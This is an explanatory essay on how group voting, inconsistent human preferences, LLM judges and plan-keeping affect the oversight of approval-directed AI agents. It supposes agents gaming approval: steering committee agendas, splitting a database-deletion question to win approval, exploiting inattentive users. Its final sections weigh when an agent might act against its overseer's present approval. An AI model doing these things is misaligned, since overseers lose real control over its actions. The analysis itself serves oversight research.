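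Even when members don't look ahead, an agenda's power is limited. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, measure the limits with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half of the voters' favorite plans on either side. A plan can't beat the current one if it is farther from the yolk's center by more than the yolk's width. In the example, the yolk is about 35 across, so getting far from the center took several votes. The yolk usually shrinks as a group grows, which makes outward moves smaller. Moves toward the center are easier, so Feld and colleagues expect ordinary agendas to end up near it.

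An agent that proposes changes for a committee to vote on sets the committee's agenda. If it searches widely for changes that will pass, it may find outward moves that an ordinary chair would never think of.

### The discursive dilemma

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts and reasons. Suppose three reviewers are considering an agent's request to delete an old database. They agree that the agent should delete it only if there is a complete backup and nobody still uses the database.

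| Reviewer | Is the backup complete? | Is the database unused? | Should the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, they proved that no voting rule that meets three natural requirements always gives a complete and consistent set of answers. The rule must accept any consistent views the members may have, count every member equally, and decide every question by the same method, using only the members' answers to that question.

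The agent gets two approvals and deletes the database if it asks about the conditions one at a time, but it is refused if it asks directly about the deletion. If the group always votes on the conditions, the agent gets consistent reasons that it can apply to later cases, but it may take an action that every reviewer opposes. Suppose there is a third condition, that no court has ordered the company to keep the data, and each reviewer doubts a different condition. All three conditions pass 2–1, as the town's projects did, although all three reviewers think the agent should leave the database alone. Always voting on the action avoids this, but leaves the agent without a consistent explanation to learn from.

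### What the remedies cost

Separate votes work better if the members' preferences are separable, which here means that nobody's view of one project depends on which others go ahead. Members can then vote without guessing how the other votes will turn out. If one combination would beat every other in a direct vote, voting on the projects one by one will also select it, because it beats each alternative that differs from it by a single project, so a majority must agree with its decision on every project. But a limited budget makes preferences inseparable, since money spent on the library can't go to the playground.

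Even with separable preferences, a committee can turn down a plan that all its members want. Suppose three members vote separately on three projects, each worth 5 points to a different member and −2 points to each of the other two. Every project fails 2–1. If all three went ahead, each member would gain $5-2-2=1$ point, so everyone would rather have all three than none. An agent that added up the members' ratings instead of counting votes would approve each project, because each has a total of 1 point. However, adding ratings assumes that a point means the same to every member, and it gives members a reason to exaggerate.

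Circles also disappear if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that everyone sees the options in the same order along a line, has one favorite, and likes options less the farther they are from it in either direction. If the members' favorite total budgets are $80,000, $100,000 and $150,000, then $100,000 beats every other amount. The members who favor $100,000 and $150,000 vote for it over any lower amount, and the members who favor $80,000 and $100,000 vote for it over any higher amount.

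But few plans differ in only one respect. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered having groups vote on one dimension at a time. If Maya, Omar and Ruth vote separately on parks and roads, the middle favorite is $100,000 for each. This is Maya's favorite budget, and no proposal that changes only one of the amounts can beat it. Omar and Ruth would both prefer $130,000 for each, but they can't propose it because it changes both amounts. If the committee instead voted on total spending and then on the difference between parks and roads, the middle favorites would be $260,000 and zero, which gives $130,000 for each. So whoever decides how to divide the question still has a lot of influence over the answer.

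Voting on whole packages deals with the problem more directly. Brams and colleagues discuss letting people either approve every combination they find acceptable or rank the combinations. Under one ranking method, the Borda count, a package gets a point each time a member ranks it above another package. The ballot can leave out unaffordable packages, so the committee would never approve $120,000 of projects. But the members would still disagree. In the committee's circle, each affordable pair is one member's first choice, another's second and another's third, so all the pairs tie with 3 points each.

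The number of possible packages also grows quickly. Three yes-or-no projects make eight combinations, and the homeowner's thirty upgrades make more than a billion. Nobody can rank that many, so an overseer or committee would have to choose from a shortlist, and an agent that drew up the shortlist could leave out the package they would have liked best.

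## How consistent human and AI overseers are in tests

The professor's trouble with her three contracts arises only for overseers with circular preferences. Psychologists have looked for such preferences in people for decades, and AI researchers now look for them in language models that judge other models' work. The number they find depends heavily on how they distinguish circular preferences from ordinary mistakes.

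### Tversky's gambles

In the best-known experiment, Tversky offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles on a spinner (*Intransitivity of Preferences*, 1969). Each card showed the prize in dollars but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
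| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances of winning between neighboring gambles and take the bigger prize. The difference between A and E would be too large to ignore. Someone who chose this way would prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

He first tested 18 students and kept the eight who leaned toward this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each made every comparison 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbors, but chose E over A 85% of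 the time.

Because Tversky selected his subjects, the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are. He only wanted to know whether he could produce them reliably. He also tested 36 other students in a single session. Thirteen showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when he made the differences in the chances of winning larger.

In Tversky's second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants, and none realized that their preferences were circular. Some denied it and asked to see the records. One student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but when Tversky explained the rule that produces such cycles, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. So an overseer's confidence that her choices are consistent is weak evidence that they are.

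Tversky thought that how people see their options also affects how consistent their choices are. People who see one complete option at a time are more likely to give each an overall value, which rules out cycles. Seeing the options compared feature by feature makes them more likely to weigh the differences, which can produce cycles. An agent that describes each proposed step by what it would change encourages people to weigh differences.

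### An adviser who seems to go in circles

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates a flaw in counting majorities with the example of Jim, a graduate student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She chooses the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, and she chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center just as often.

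She always chooses the place closer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to the alumni center on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ranking on any one day is consistent, but her preferences look circular because Jim's totals combine three rankings, just as a majority vote combined the town committee's.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether people's choices could come from any mixture of consistent rankings. For example, another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If his choices come from such a mixture, he must hold both preferences at least 80% of the time. Every consistent ranking with both preferences also puts A above C, so he must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If he does so only 70% of the time, no such mixture can explain his choices.

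By this test, only one of Tversky's eight selected students departed significantly from a mixture of consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't selected, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. One student departed significantly on two of the three sets, and no other student did on any set.

According to this reanalysis, most of the students did not have circular preferences at any one moment, but an agent working for a similar overseer could still get stuck in a cycle. Suppose an agent books rooms for Jim's adviser and doesn't know her timetable. It predicts that she will probably prefer the library to the coffee shop, the alumni center to the library, and the coffee shop to the alumni center. If it makes every change she would probably approve, it will never stop rebooking. If it asked her directly on a particular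 day, it would stop after two changes at most. An agent that predicts approval can therefore create a cycle even when its overseer's preferences are never circular, unless it knows which facts those preferences depend on.

### Separating cycles from slips

In a reply titled *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence for circular preferences was weak but objected to the new test. Suppose someone makes all three comparisons on each of 100 occasions. On 66 of them she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and on the other 34 she has the opposite cycle. Her preferences are circular every time, yet overall she chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% of the time and A over C 34% of the time, and these percentages pass the test.

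The test can also fail someone whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a person always ranks A above B above C but gives the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 30% of the time when comparing A with C. That person would choose the higher-ranked option 90%, 90% and 70% of the time. These figures match the second adviser's, so he may have had one fixed ranking and sometimes misstated it.

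Birnbaum's solution is to ask each question twice in the same session and treat a reversed answer as a slip. If the chance of a slip is $e$, the chance of a reversal is

$$2e(1-e),$$

because exactly one of the two answers must be a slip. Someone who reverses 18% of her answers therefore has a slip rate of 10%. Once researchers know how often people slip on each question, they can estimate how often their underlying preferences are circular.

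*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) applied this method to gambles designed to produce cycles. The design came from *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018), which found that cycles could be the most common pattern. In one example, each gamble has three equally likely prizes in pounds.

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 |
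| Z | 27, 5, 5 |

If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Birnbaum had 22 people answer each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Most people's answers were consistent with a ranking, but seven people had circular preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study. An agent trained on an overseer's old ratings may therefore be wrong about her current preferences, even if she was never inconsistent within a session.

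Another way to separate cycles from slips is to measure how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster and make fewer mistakes when they have a stronger preference. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) prove that we can infer a preference for X over Y if, for every time limit, people choose X within that limit at least as often as they choose Y. This holds for any form of noise in the choices, as long as stronger preferences produce faster choices.

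They applied this to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 people, and checked every loop of gambles for which they could infer all of a person's preferences. On average, those preferences were circular in 19% of the loops in the first experiment and 14% in the second. People differed widely, and in the second experiment the share ranged from zero to half.

People typically accepted a series of small exchanges that they would have rejected as one large exchange. One person in the second experiment preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and preferred the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. This reverses Tversky's pattern, because the person favored better odds in the small comparisons and the bigger prize in the large one. Similarly, each step on the self-torturer's dial is acceptable, but the total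 change is not.

Both newer methods detect some cycles that slips can't explain. But the gambles involved awkward trade-offs, and Birnbaum's came from a design intended to produce cycles, so the rates don't measure how often an overseer would make cyclic choices about ordinary requests.

### What slips and cycles cost

Tversky's students played one of their chosen gambles at the end, but nobody traded with them. We can use their choices to estimate how a money pump would have worked. Suppose a trader deals with the student who chose E over A 85% of the time, charging a fee too small to affect any choice. The trader offers swaps from A to E, then to D, C, B and back to A, repeating each offer until the student accepts. The student would accept these swaps 85%, 85%, 80%, 85% and 75% of the time, so a full cycle would take about six offers on average.

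Occasional slips can also lead someone through a full lap of swaps. Someone who flips a coin over every offer completes a lap in ten offers on average. Someone who consistently ranks the gambles from A down to E, but slips 10% of the time, takes about 14, because she quickly accepts the four swaps that improve her position and eventually accepts the bad swap from A to E by mistake.

These figures assume that the person answers every offer herself and never notices the loop. An approval-directed agent that predicts her usual choices would behave differently. For the person with a 10% slip rate, it would always refuse the swap from A to E, protecting her from her own mistakes. For Tversky's student, it would accept all five swaps every time and complete a lap in five offers. An overseer therefore needs to know whether her inconsistency comes from slips or from cyclic preferences, because accurate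 prediction prevents losses from slips but increases losses from cycles.

### When the judge is a language model

Developers often use language models to compare other models' answers, and these verdicts can also form cycles. Comparing three answers in pairs gives eight possible sets of verdicts, two of which are cycles, so a judge that flips a coin each time produces a cycle 25% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) point out that people's choices are often transitive even when they are partly random, so a small number of cycles doesn't prove that someone has stable preferences.

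*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to a wide range of instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on document summaries. The three papers measured cycles in somewhat different ways, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

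| Judge | What it compared | Share of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4–8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 0.8–4.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of the instructions. Stronger judges generally have fewer cycles, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier research. The best current models may therefore do better than these older ones.

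Cycles are more common when the options are similar in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was 4% when the three models that wrote the answers differed clearly in ability and 8% when they were about equally good. Because the answers in a cycle are mostly similar in quality, any one bad verdict does limited damage, but the total cost can still grow if the agent keeps making changes and each one has a fee.

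A low average can also hide a few very unreliable cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* found that the typical document produced no cycles and that a small fraction of documents accounted for most of them. A developer who checks a random sample may therefore find no cycles. But an agent that keeps looking for approved changes will move on from cases where the judge is consistent and has already approved the best option, so it will spend most of its time in cases where the judge's preferences form a cycle.

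With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts reduced cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. A checklist of what to look for helped slightly. Letting the judge declare a tie produced more cycles, and so did asking it to reason step by step, even though that made it less sensitive to order. Cycles remained even on instructions where order made no difference, so Xu and colleagues think the judge applies different criteria to different pairs.

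Developers who train a model on comparisons often avoid cycles in another way, by fitting a score to each answer. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives answers $i$ and $j$ the scores $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ and predicts that a rater will choose $i$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

As with the professor's contracts, fixed scores rule out cycles, but they may fail to capture what the raters cared about. If human raters made the same choices as Jim's adviser, the best-fitting scores for the three places would be equal. The agent would then treat the adviser as indifferent between the places, although she has a clear favorite every day.

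### A ranking that exists only on average

Averaging can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as disloyalty and unfairness. Each model compared the categories in 12 sets of examples, which varied in how serious the violations were and which one came first.

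A single ranking could explain the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the category Grok had ranked worst became the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. Yet none of these average rankings matched the model's ranking in any individual set. An agent trained on the averages would learn a consistent set of values that its overseer never applied. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so their answers might be different if they could reason.

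*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) explains such inconsistency as a mixture of several rankings, like the adviser's. The researchers asked seven models to compare jokes, people in a moral dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the dilemma, where a runaway car has to hit someone, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking with random noise could explain the models' choices, even after the researchers accounted for wording and order. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better.

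This seems to conflict with Wasson and colleagues' finding that a mixture of rankings fit only 13 of their 60 sets. But their test didn't allow for slips, and Birnbaum's example shows that a few slips can make even a single ranking fail it. Chawla and colleagues did allow for slips within each ranking.

They suggest that the rankings reflect the different values of the people whose writing and feedback trained the models. That may be true of jokes and moral dilemmas. It can't be the whole explanation, because some models also seemed to have several rankings of cities by population, which have only one right order. Some of the rankings may just come from different ways of guessing.

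If a judge switches between rankings, asking it once per step is risky, because it may approve one step under one ranking and the next step under another. Asking it many times and averaging the answers gives steadier ratings, but if the judge compares options in pairs, the averages can still place A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Approving a coding agent's steps

Coding agents are a familiar case of step-by-step approval because they can ask their users for permission before running a command or editing a file. If a user approves 970 of an agent's 1,000 requests, that approval rate could mean either that the agent proposed 970 good steps or that the user stopped reading.

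An overseer's speed also doesn't show whether she considered the request. When people choose between gambles, a quick choice suggests a strong preference, but a quick approval may mean either that the request was obviously fine or that she clicked without looking. Similarly, if she approves more requests as she gains experience, or turns on automatic approval, she may have learned that the agent is reliable or grown tired of the questions.

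A developer could check whether a user is paying attention by adding some harmless test requests that a careful user would refuse. If she normally refuses 3% of requests and also refuses only 3% of the test requests, she probably isn't paying attention. The developer could also repeat some requests, as Birnbaum did, to estimate how often she makes mistakes.

A perfectly attentive user could still reject the result, as the homeowner did with her kitchen. If a user reads and approves forty requests to add a small software library, her approvals don't show whether she is delighted with the program or would never have agreed to maintain forty outside libraries. To find out, someone has to show her the whole list and ask whether she wants it.

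## Approving plans and sticking to them

An overseer can compare complete plans before any work starts, approve one, and have her agent carry it out. With this approach, the homeowner would have approved the plain $12,000 kitchen on the first day, and the builder would never have asked her about a quieter fan.

Complete plans are hard to write because they have to cover everything that might happen. Suppose a job involves five yes-or-no decisions, and one of two things can happen between each decision and the next. A complete plan has to cover $1+2+4+8+16=31$ situations, so there are $2^{31}$ possible plans, or more than two billion. Even a complete plan helps only if someone sticks to it when the overseer would now approve something else.

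### One decision tree, three ways through it

In the earlier example, the overseer's agent has a 25% chance of winning a contract. In advance, she prefers the risky method, with its 80% chance of 4,000, but after a win she prefers the safe method's certain 3,000.

Suppose she can also pay a nonrefundable fee of 20 at the start to sign up a subcontractor who will use the risky method if the bid wins, whatever she says by then. Suppose too that, in advance, she prefers the risky plan with this fee to the safe plan without it.

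| How she chooses | Before the bid | If the bid wins | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | Doesn't sign | Safe method | 25% chance of 3,000 |
| With sophistication | Signs | Risky method, because she has no choice | 20% chance of 4,000, minus 20 in every case |
| Resolutely | Doesn't sign | Risky method, because she planned it | 20% chance of 4,000 |

The sophisticated overseer signs because she predicts that she would otherwise switch to the safe method. This is the best she can do given how she would choose later, but she pays 20 for a plan that she could have followed for free. The resolute overseer keeps the 20, but she has to turn down a certain 3,000 when she prefers it to the gamble, and the gamble has a one-in-five chance of earning her nothing.

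Without the subcontractor, the sophisticated overseer would still avoid buying equipment for a method she foresees she won't use, but she wouldn't get the plan she wanted.

An approval-directed agent will use the risky method only if she rates it higher after the win, so her earlier approval of the plan has no effect unless it changes that rating.

### The case for resoluteness

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that rational people are resolute. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute person looks at all the outcomes she could reach, picks a plan that leads to one worth choosing, and then follows that plan at each choice. McClennen's main argument is that sophisticated people do worse by their own standards, as the overseer does when she pays the subcontractor. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) made a similar argument about the rules of a society,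 that people who treat a rule as no more than a maxim have to settle for a second-best outcome.

Why should the overseer follow her earlier plan once she has won the contract? According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen's answer is that the later self has an incentive to do so when resoluteness is best for the person as a whole. The resolute overseer is 20 richer than she would have been if she had needed the subcontractor. But she already has that 20, and she could take the certain 3,000 as well.

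McClennen saw this as a problem of cooperation. *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998) argues that rational people can use plans to coordinate with their future selves. The philosopher Natalie Gold also treats self-control as cooperation among a series of short-lived agents, each of whom chooses at a particular time. She explains willpower by team reasoning, in which each agent can ask what the team should do instead of what to do as an individual.

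David Gauthier reached a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and McClennen both think that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that serves them best, even when it leads to an action that isn't the best one available at that moment. Bratman's defense is more cautious. He thinks there is rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, because people can't benefit from plans they don't take seriously. He originally concluded that this sometimes requires people to act against their present preferences, but he has more recently suggested that the pressure may be to change those preferences.

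All of these views face a dilemma that Andreou describes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. If the planned step is the best one anyway, committing to it seems redundant, and if it isn't, keeping the commitment seems irrational.

Rabinowicz considers resoluteness desirable but doesn't think rationality requires it. People differ in how well they can control their later choices, and most find this control harder over longer periods. He proposes a compromise called wise choice, in which a person considers only the plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them, and picks the best of those. An overseer who knows she can resist the 3,000 should plan on the risky method and keep her 20, while one who knows she can't should sign with the subcontractor.

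Resoluteness also requires a plan worth keeping. If the professor's circular preferences are of the vicious kind, she can't choose reasonably among the three contracts, so she has no plan to stick to. McClennen avoids this difficulty by assuming that some option is always worth choosing.

### Six readings of resolute choice

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six things philosophers have meant by resoluteness and rejects all of them as replies to money pumps. The table applies them to the overseer who planned on the risky method and has just won the contract.

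| Reading | What happens after the win | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She prefers the safe method but uses the risky one | It is irrational to choose against her overall preference |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made her prefer the risky method | If she has to change her preferences to avoid a loss, the old ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan has made her unable to use the safe method | People can still break a plan after adopting it |
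| Second-order | She prefers the safe method, but a higher-order preference for steadfastness wins | Her overall preferences should already include that one |
| Fine-grained | She cares about keeping to the plan, so she prefers the risky method | A past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything now |
| Conservative | She keeps to the plan unless she prefers to drop it, so she uses the safe method | If she has no preference either way, dropping the plan isn't irrational |

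Gauthier, who holds the counter-preferential view, could say that the overseer is better off following the plan than she would have been without one. Gustafsson answers that this comparison mattered when the overseer adopted the plan but no longer does, because her alternative now is the safe method, which she prefers.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, offers a better reply by applying the standards of rationality to the whole series of choices instead of to each one. One standard she discusses, the uncovered-choice rule, forbids an option if the person prefers another option that also beats everything the first one beats. The rule forbids the professor from ending up with contract A minus $20, because she prefers A, and A beats everything that A minus $20 beats. Contracts A, B and C all remain permissible, even though she likes each one less than one of the others. People with circular preferences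 already have to make some choices like this, since the professor would have to make one if she chose from all three contracts at once.

The rule also works well for the self-torturer. If, as before, she prefers the lower of two settings when they are at least 150 apart, the rule permits her to stop anywhere from 0 to 298 and forbids every higher setting. It forbids 299, for example, because setting 0 beats 299 and also beats every setting that 299 beats (150 to 298, and everything from 449 up).

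Thoma adds that preferences can misrepresent what a person cares about. People usually form preferences by weighing several considerations, and they can weigh these badly. When they do, acting against the resulting preference may serve them better than acting on it.

Gustafsson also objects to the revision and constraint readings. If adopting a plan can change the overseer's preferences or limit what she can do later, then adopting it is an extra option, and the decision tree should include it, just as Ulysses's tree includes the option of being tied to the mast. That option might also have drawbacks that make it not worth taking. Rabinowicz had already answered a version of this objection. He argued that a resolute person could drop the plan at any step and has to decide each time to continue, so her resolve doesn't change the tree.

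That answer supports the revision reading. An overseer may also not mind being told that her old preferences were irrational, since she wants to avoid the loss. Gustafsson himself says in *Money-Pump Arguments* that people who revise their preferences to escape a money pump seem to have "learned the lesson".

The constraint reading, which goes back to Strotz, is harder to defend as an account of people. It could be true of a machine, though, since a developer could build an agent that can't depart from a plan once it has started. This really would be an extra option, but the agent couldn't change course even when it had a good reason to.

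The fine-grained reading avoids the objection to second-order preferences by including steadfastness in the description of the outcome. The economist Mark Machina gives an example that seems to support this reading. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers to decide by tossing a coin. If Abigail wins, the mother then prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she could still give it to Benjamin. She seems to be rational and to care about a possibility that has gone. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, which makes giving Abigail the treat after a toss a different outcome from simply handing it to her. He doesn't think making a plan changes an outcome in this way.

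If the agent has hired people to carry out the risky method, dropping the plan lets them down, and the overseer can reasonably count that as part of the outcome. But this reason for keeping the plan doesn't apply if the overseer made it five minutes ago and told nobody.

The conservative reading, which comes from Rabinowicz, is the least demanding. It would stop Abraham from turning back at the foot of the mountain, because he can't rank turning back against the sacrifice he set out to make. It wouldn't get the contract overseer the plan she wanted, or stop the professor from paying $20 in the Upfront Money Pump. Even if Gustafsson is right that breaking such a policy isn't irrational, the policy can still be worth having, because it never makes an overseer act against a preference and, like the rule about rejected options, it prevents some pointless losses.

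### Separability

Most of this dispute is about separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still available. Suppose one overseer has just won the contract and another has inherited an identical one. Both can now choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. If separability holds, any reason for one of them to take the gamble is also a reason for the other. McClennen thinks the first overseer can have a reason that the second lacks, because she planned to take the gamble.

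*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines the economist Peter Hammond's argument that a rational person acts on her preferences at each step and also follows the plan she would have picked at the start. Under some technical assumptions, only people whose preferences satisfy independence can always do both. The contract overseer's preferences violate independence, so she has to give up one or the other.

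Hammond's critics disagree about where he went wrong. Teddy Seidenfeld accepts that people like the overseer will abandon their plans but doesn't consider this irrational, because the better course isn't available to them. McClennen agrees with Hammond that abandoning the plan would be irrational but thinks they can avoid doing so. The paper argues that the answer depends on what a person ultimately cares about. If the overseer values certainty for its own sake, the safe method gives her something she wants, and nobody can show that choosing it serves her ends badly. If she cares only about how much money she ends up with, paying the subcontractor does serve her ends badly. But then she loses nothing she values in itself by turning down the certain 3,000, so she can keep to her plan.

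This gives an overseer a question to ask herself before she decides on the risky method. But she can't act on the answer if her agent shows her only the options currently available and never reminds her of the plan.

### Choices that someone else predicts

An overseer with coherent, stable preferences can also approve a plan and reject one of its steps. This happens when someone predicts what she will do and acts on the prediction.

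In an example from Parfit, a traveler is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. She would gladly pay that much for the ride. But once she is in town, paying gets her nothing more, so she would rather keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind.

She ranks a free ride first, a paid ride second and no ride last, and she never changes her mind. Working backward only shows her that she will keep the money at the last step and therefore won't get a ride. The Bellman equation assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, but here the next state also depends on what she would do later.

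Suppose getting to town is worth $1 million to her and the driver predicts her behavior correctly with probability $q$. A plan to pay is worth $q(1{,}000{,}000-100)$ on average, and a plan to keep the money is worth $(1-q)\,1{,}000{,}000$. The plan to pay is better if $q$ is above about 0.500025, so the driver needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Yet whenever she reaches town, she is $100 better off keeping the money.

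Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle separates the plan from the step even more sharply. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would reach her account in the morning, and she wouldn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist. By the afternoon, she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she knows this, she probably can't intend to drink, so she won't get the money.

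An approval-directed agent couldn't win the money for its overseer. Suppose the billionaire makes the agent the same offer, but replaces the toxin with a program that would disable the agent for a day. At midnight, the overseer would approve of the agent intending to run the program. But in the afternoon the agent will do whatever she rates highest, and it can predict that she won't want it to run the program.

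Gauthier and McClennen think a rational person would form the intention and then drink the toxin. Many philosophers find this absurd, even though most agree that the self-torturer should stop turning up her dial. A relevant difference is that stopping spares the self-torturer agony that still lies ahead, whereas drinking the toxin gains nothing, because the reward for intending to drink it has already been won or lost.

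### Newcomb's problem

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies how approval-directed agents handle predictions of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if they expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

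Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect after learning that the agent took it. Taking only the closed box is worth $0.9\times1{,}000{,}000=900{,}000$ dollars, and taking both is worth $0.1\times1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000=101{,}000$. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Since the agent can't change what's in the closed box, taking both is always $1,000 better.

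The overseer and the agent may follow different decision theories. Oesterheld proves that what the overseer sees determines which theory governs the agent's behavior. If she rates the agent after seeing how much money it got, the agent's theory governs, because her rating just reflects the money. If she sees only the action, her own theory governs. For example, an overseer who follows evidential decision theory rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000, so the agent takes one box whichever theory it follows.

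An overseer who favors causal theory thinks the agent should take both boxes, but she agrees that an agent that does so has probably won only $1,000. If her ratings are honest estimates of what the agent has won, they will encourage it to take one box. To encourage it to take both, she has to give ratings she knows are poor estimates.

Developers who want the overseer's judgment to decide should therefore have her rate actions before she sees their results, as in MONA. But this doesn't solve the hitchhiker's problem, because once the traveler is in town, she knows she got the ride, and keeping the money is best under both theories. Oesterheld analyzes single decisions, but he allows that a decision can be the choice of a whole policy and notes that the best policy sometimes differs from the best individual action. An overseer who wants the ride has to approve the policy of paying and make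 sure the agent follows it.

Training an agent by trial and error could make this harder. Each time the agent reached town, it would be $100 better off keeping the money than paying. It would learn to keep the money, and drivers who predicted this would stop giving it rides. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, analyzes how algorithms that learn the values of actions behave in problems like this.

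### Who should be resolute

An overseer can keep to a plan herself, or she can have an agent keep to it for her. If she keeps to it herself, she approves the risky method after the win because she planned to, and the agent does what she approves. She can still stop the agent at any step. But the plan depends on her willpower, and the agent can help only by reminding her of the plan and her reasons for it.

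A resolute agent has to act against its overseer's present approval when that conflicts with the plan, so it is no longer approval-directed at that step. Ulysses made an arrangement like this when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and resist his attempts to get free. It worked because he knew beforehand that the Sirens' song would distort his judgment. But the crew had wax in their ears, so they also wouldn't have heard him if he had spotted a leak and shouted a warning.

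The overseer who planned a hike worth 10, but now wants to see a film worth 6, shows what is at stake. If present bias is the reason, an agent that holds her to the hike makes her 4 better off by her original standards. But suppose she has just heard about a storm that lowers the value of the hike to −4. Holding her to it would then cost her 10. If a fraction $p$ of her changes of mind come from news like this and the rest come from present bias, the agent should follow her present approval when

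$$10p>4(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above $2/7$, or about 29%. The threshold is lower if the plan could lead to a disaster that she didn't foresee.

She can put some exceptions in the plan, such as canceling the hike if there is a storm, but she can't list everything she might learn. For anything else, the agent could ask her what has changed and check whether the plan already allowed for it. A storm she hadn't considered would be a reason to drop the plan, but winning the contract wouldn't, because the plan was about what to do after winning. But the agent would then have to judge her reasons, and it may judge them badly.

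A safer option is for the agent to accept every change of mind but wait a day before acting on those that aren't urgent. This would protect her from some impulses without letting the agent overrule her. It would also reduce the risk that resoluteness becomes rigidity and stops people from achieving their other ends, a concern described in a project in the SCOOP research program.

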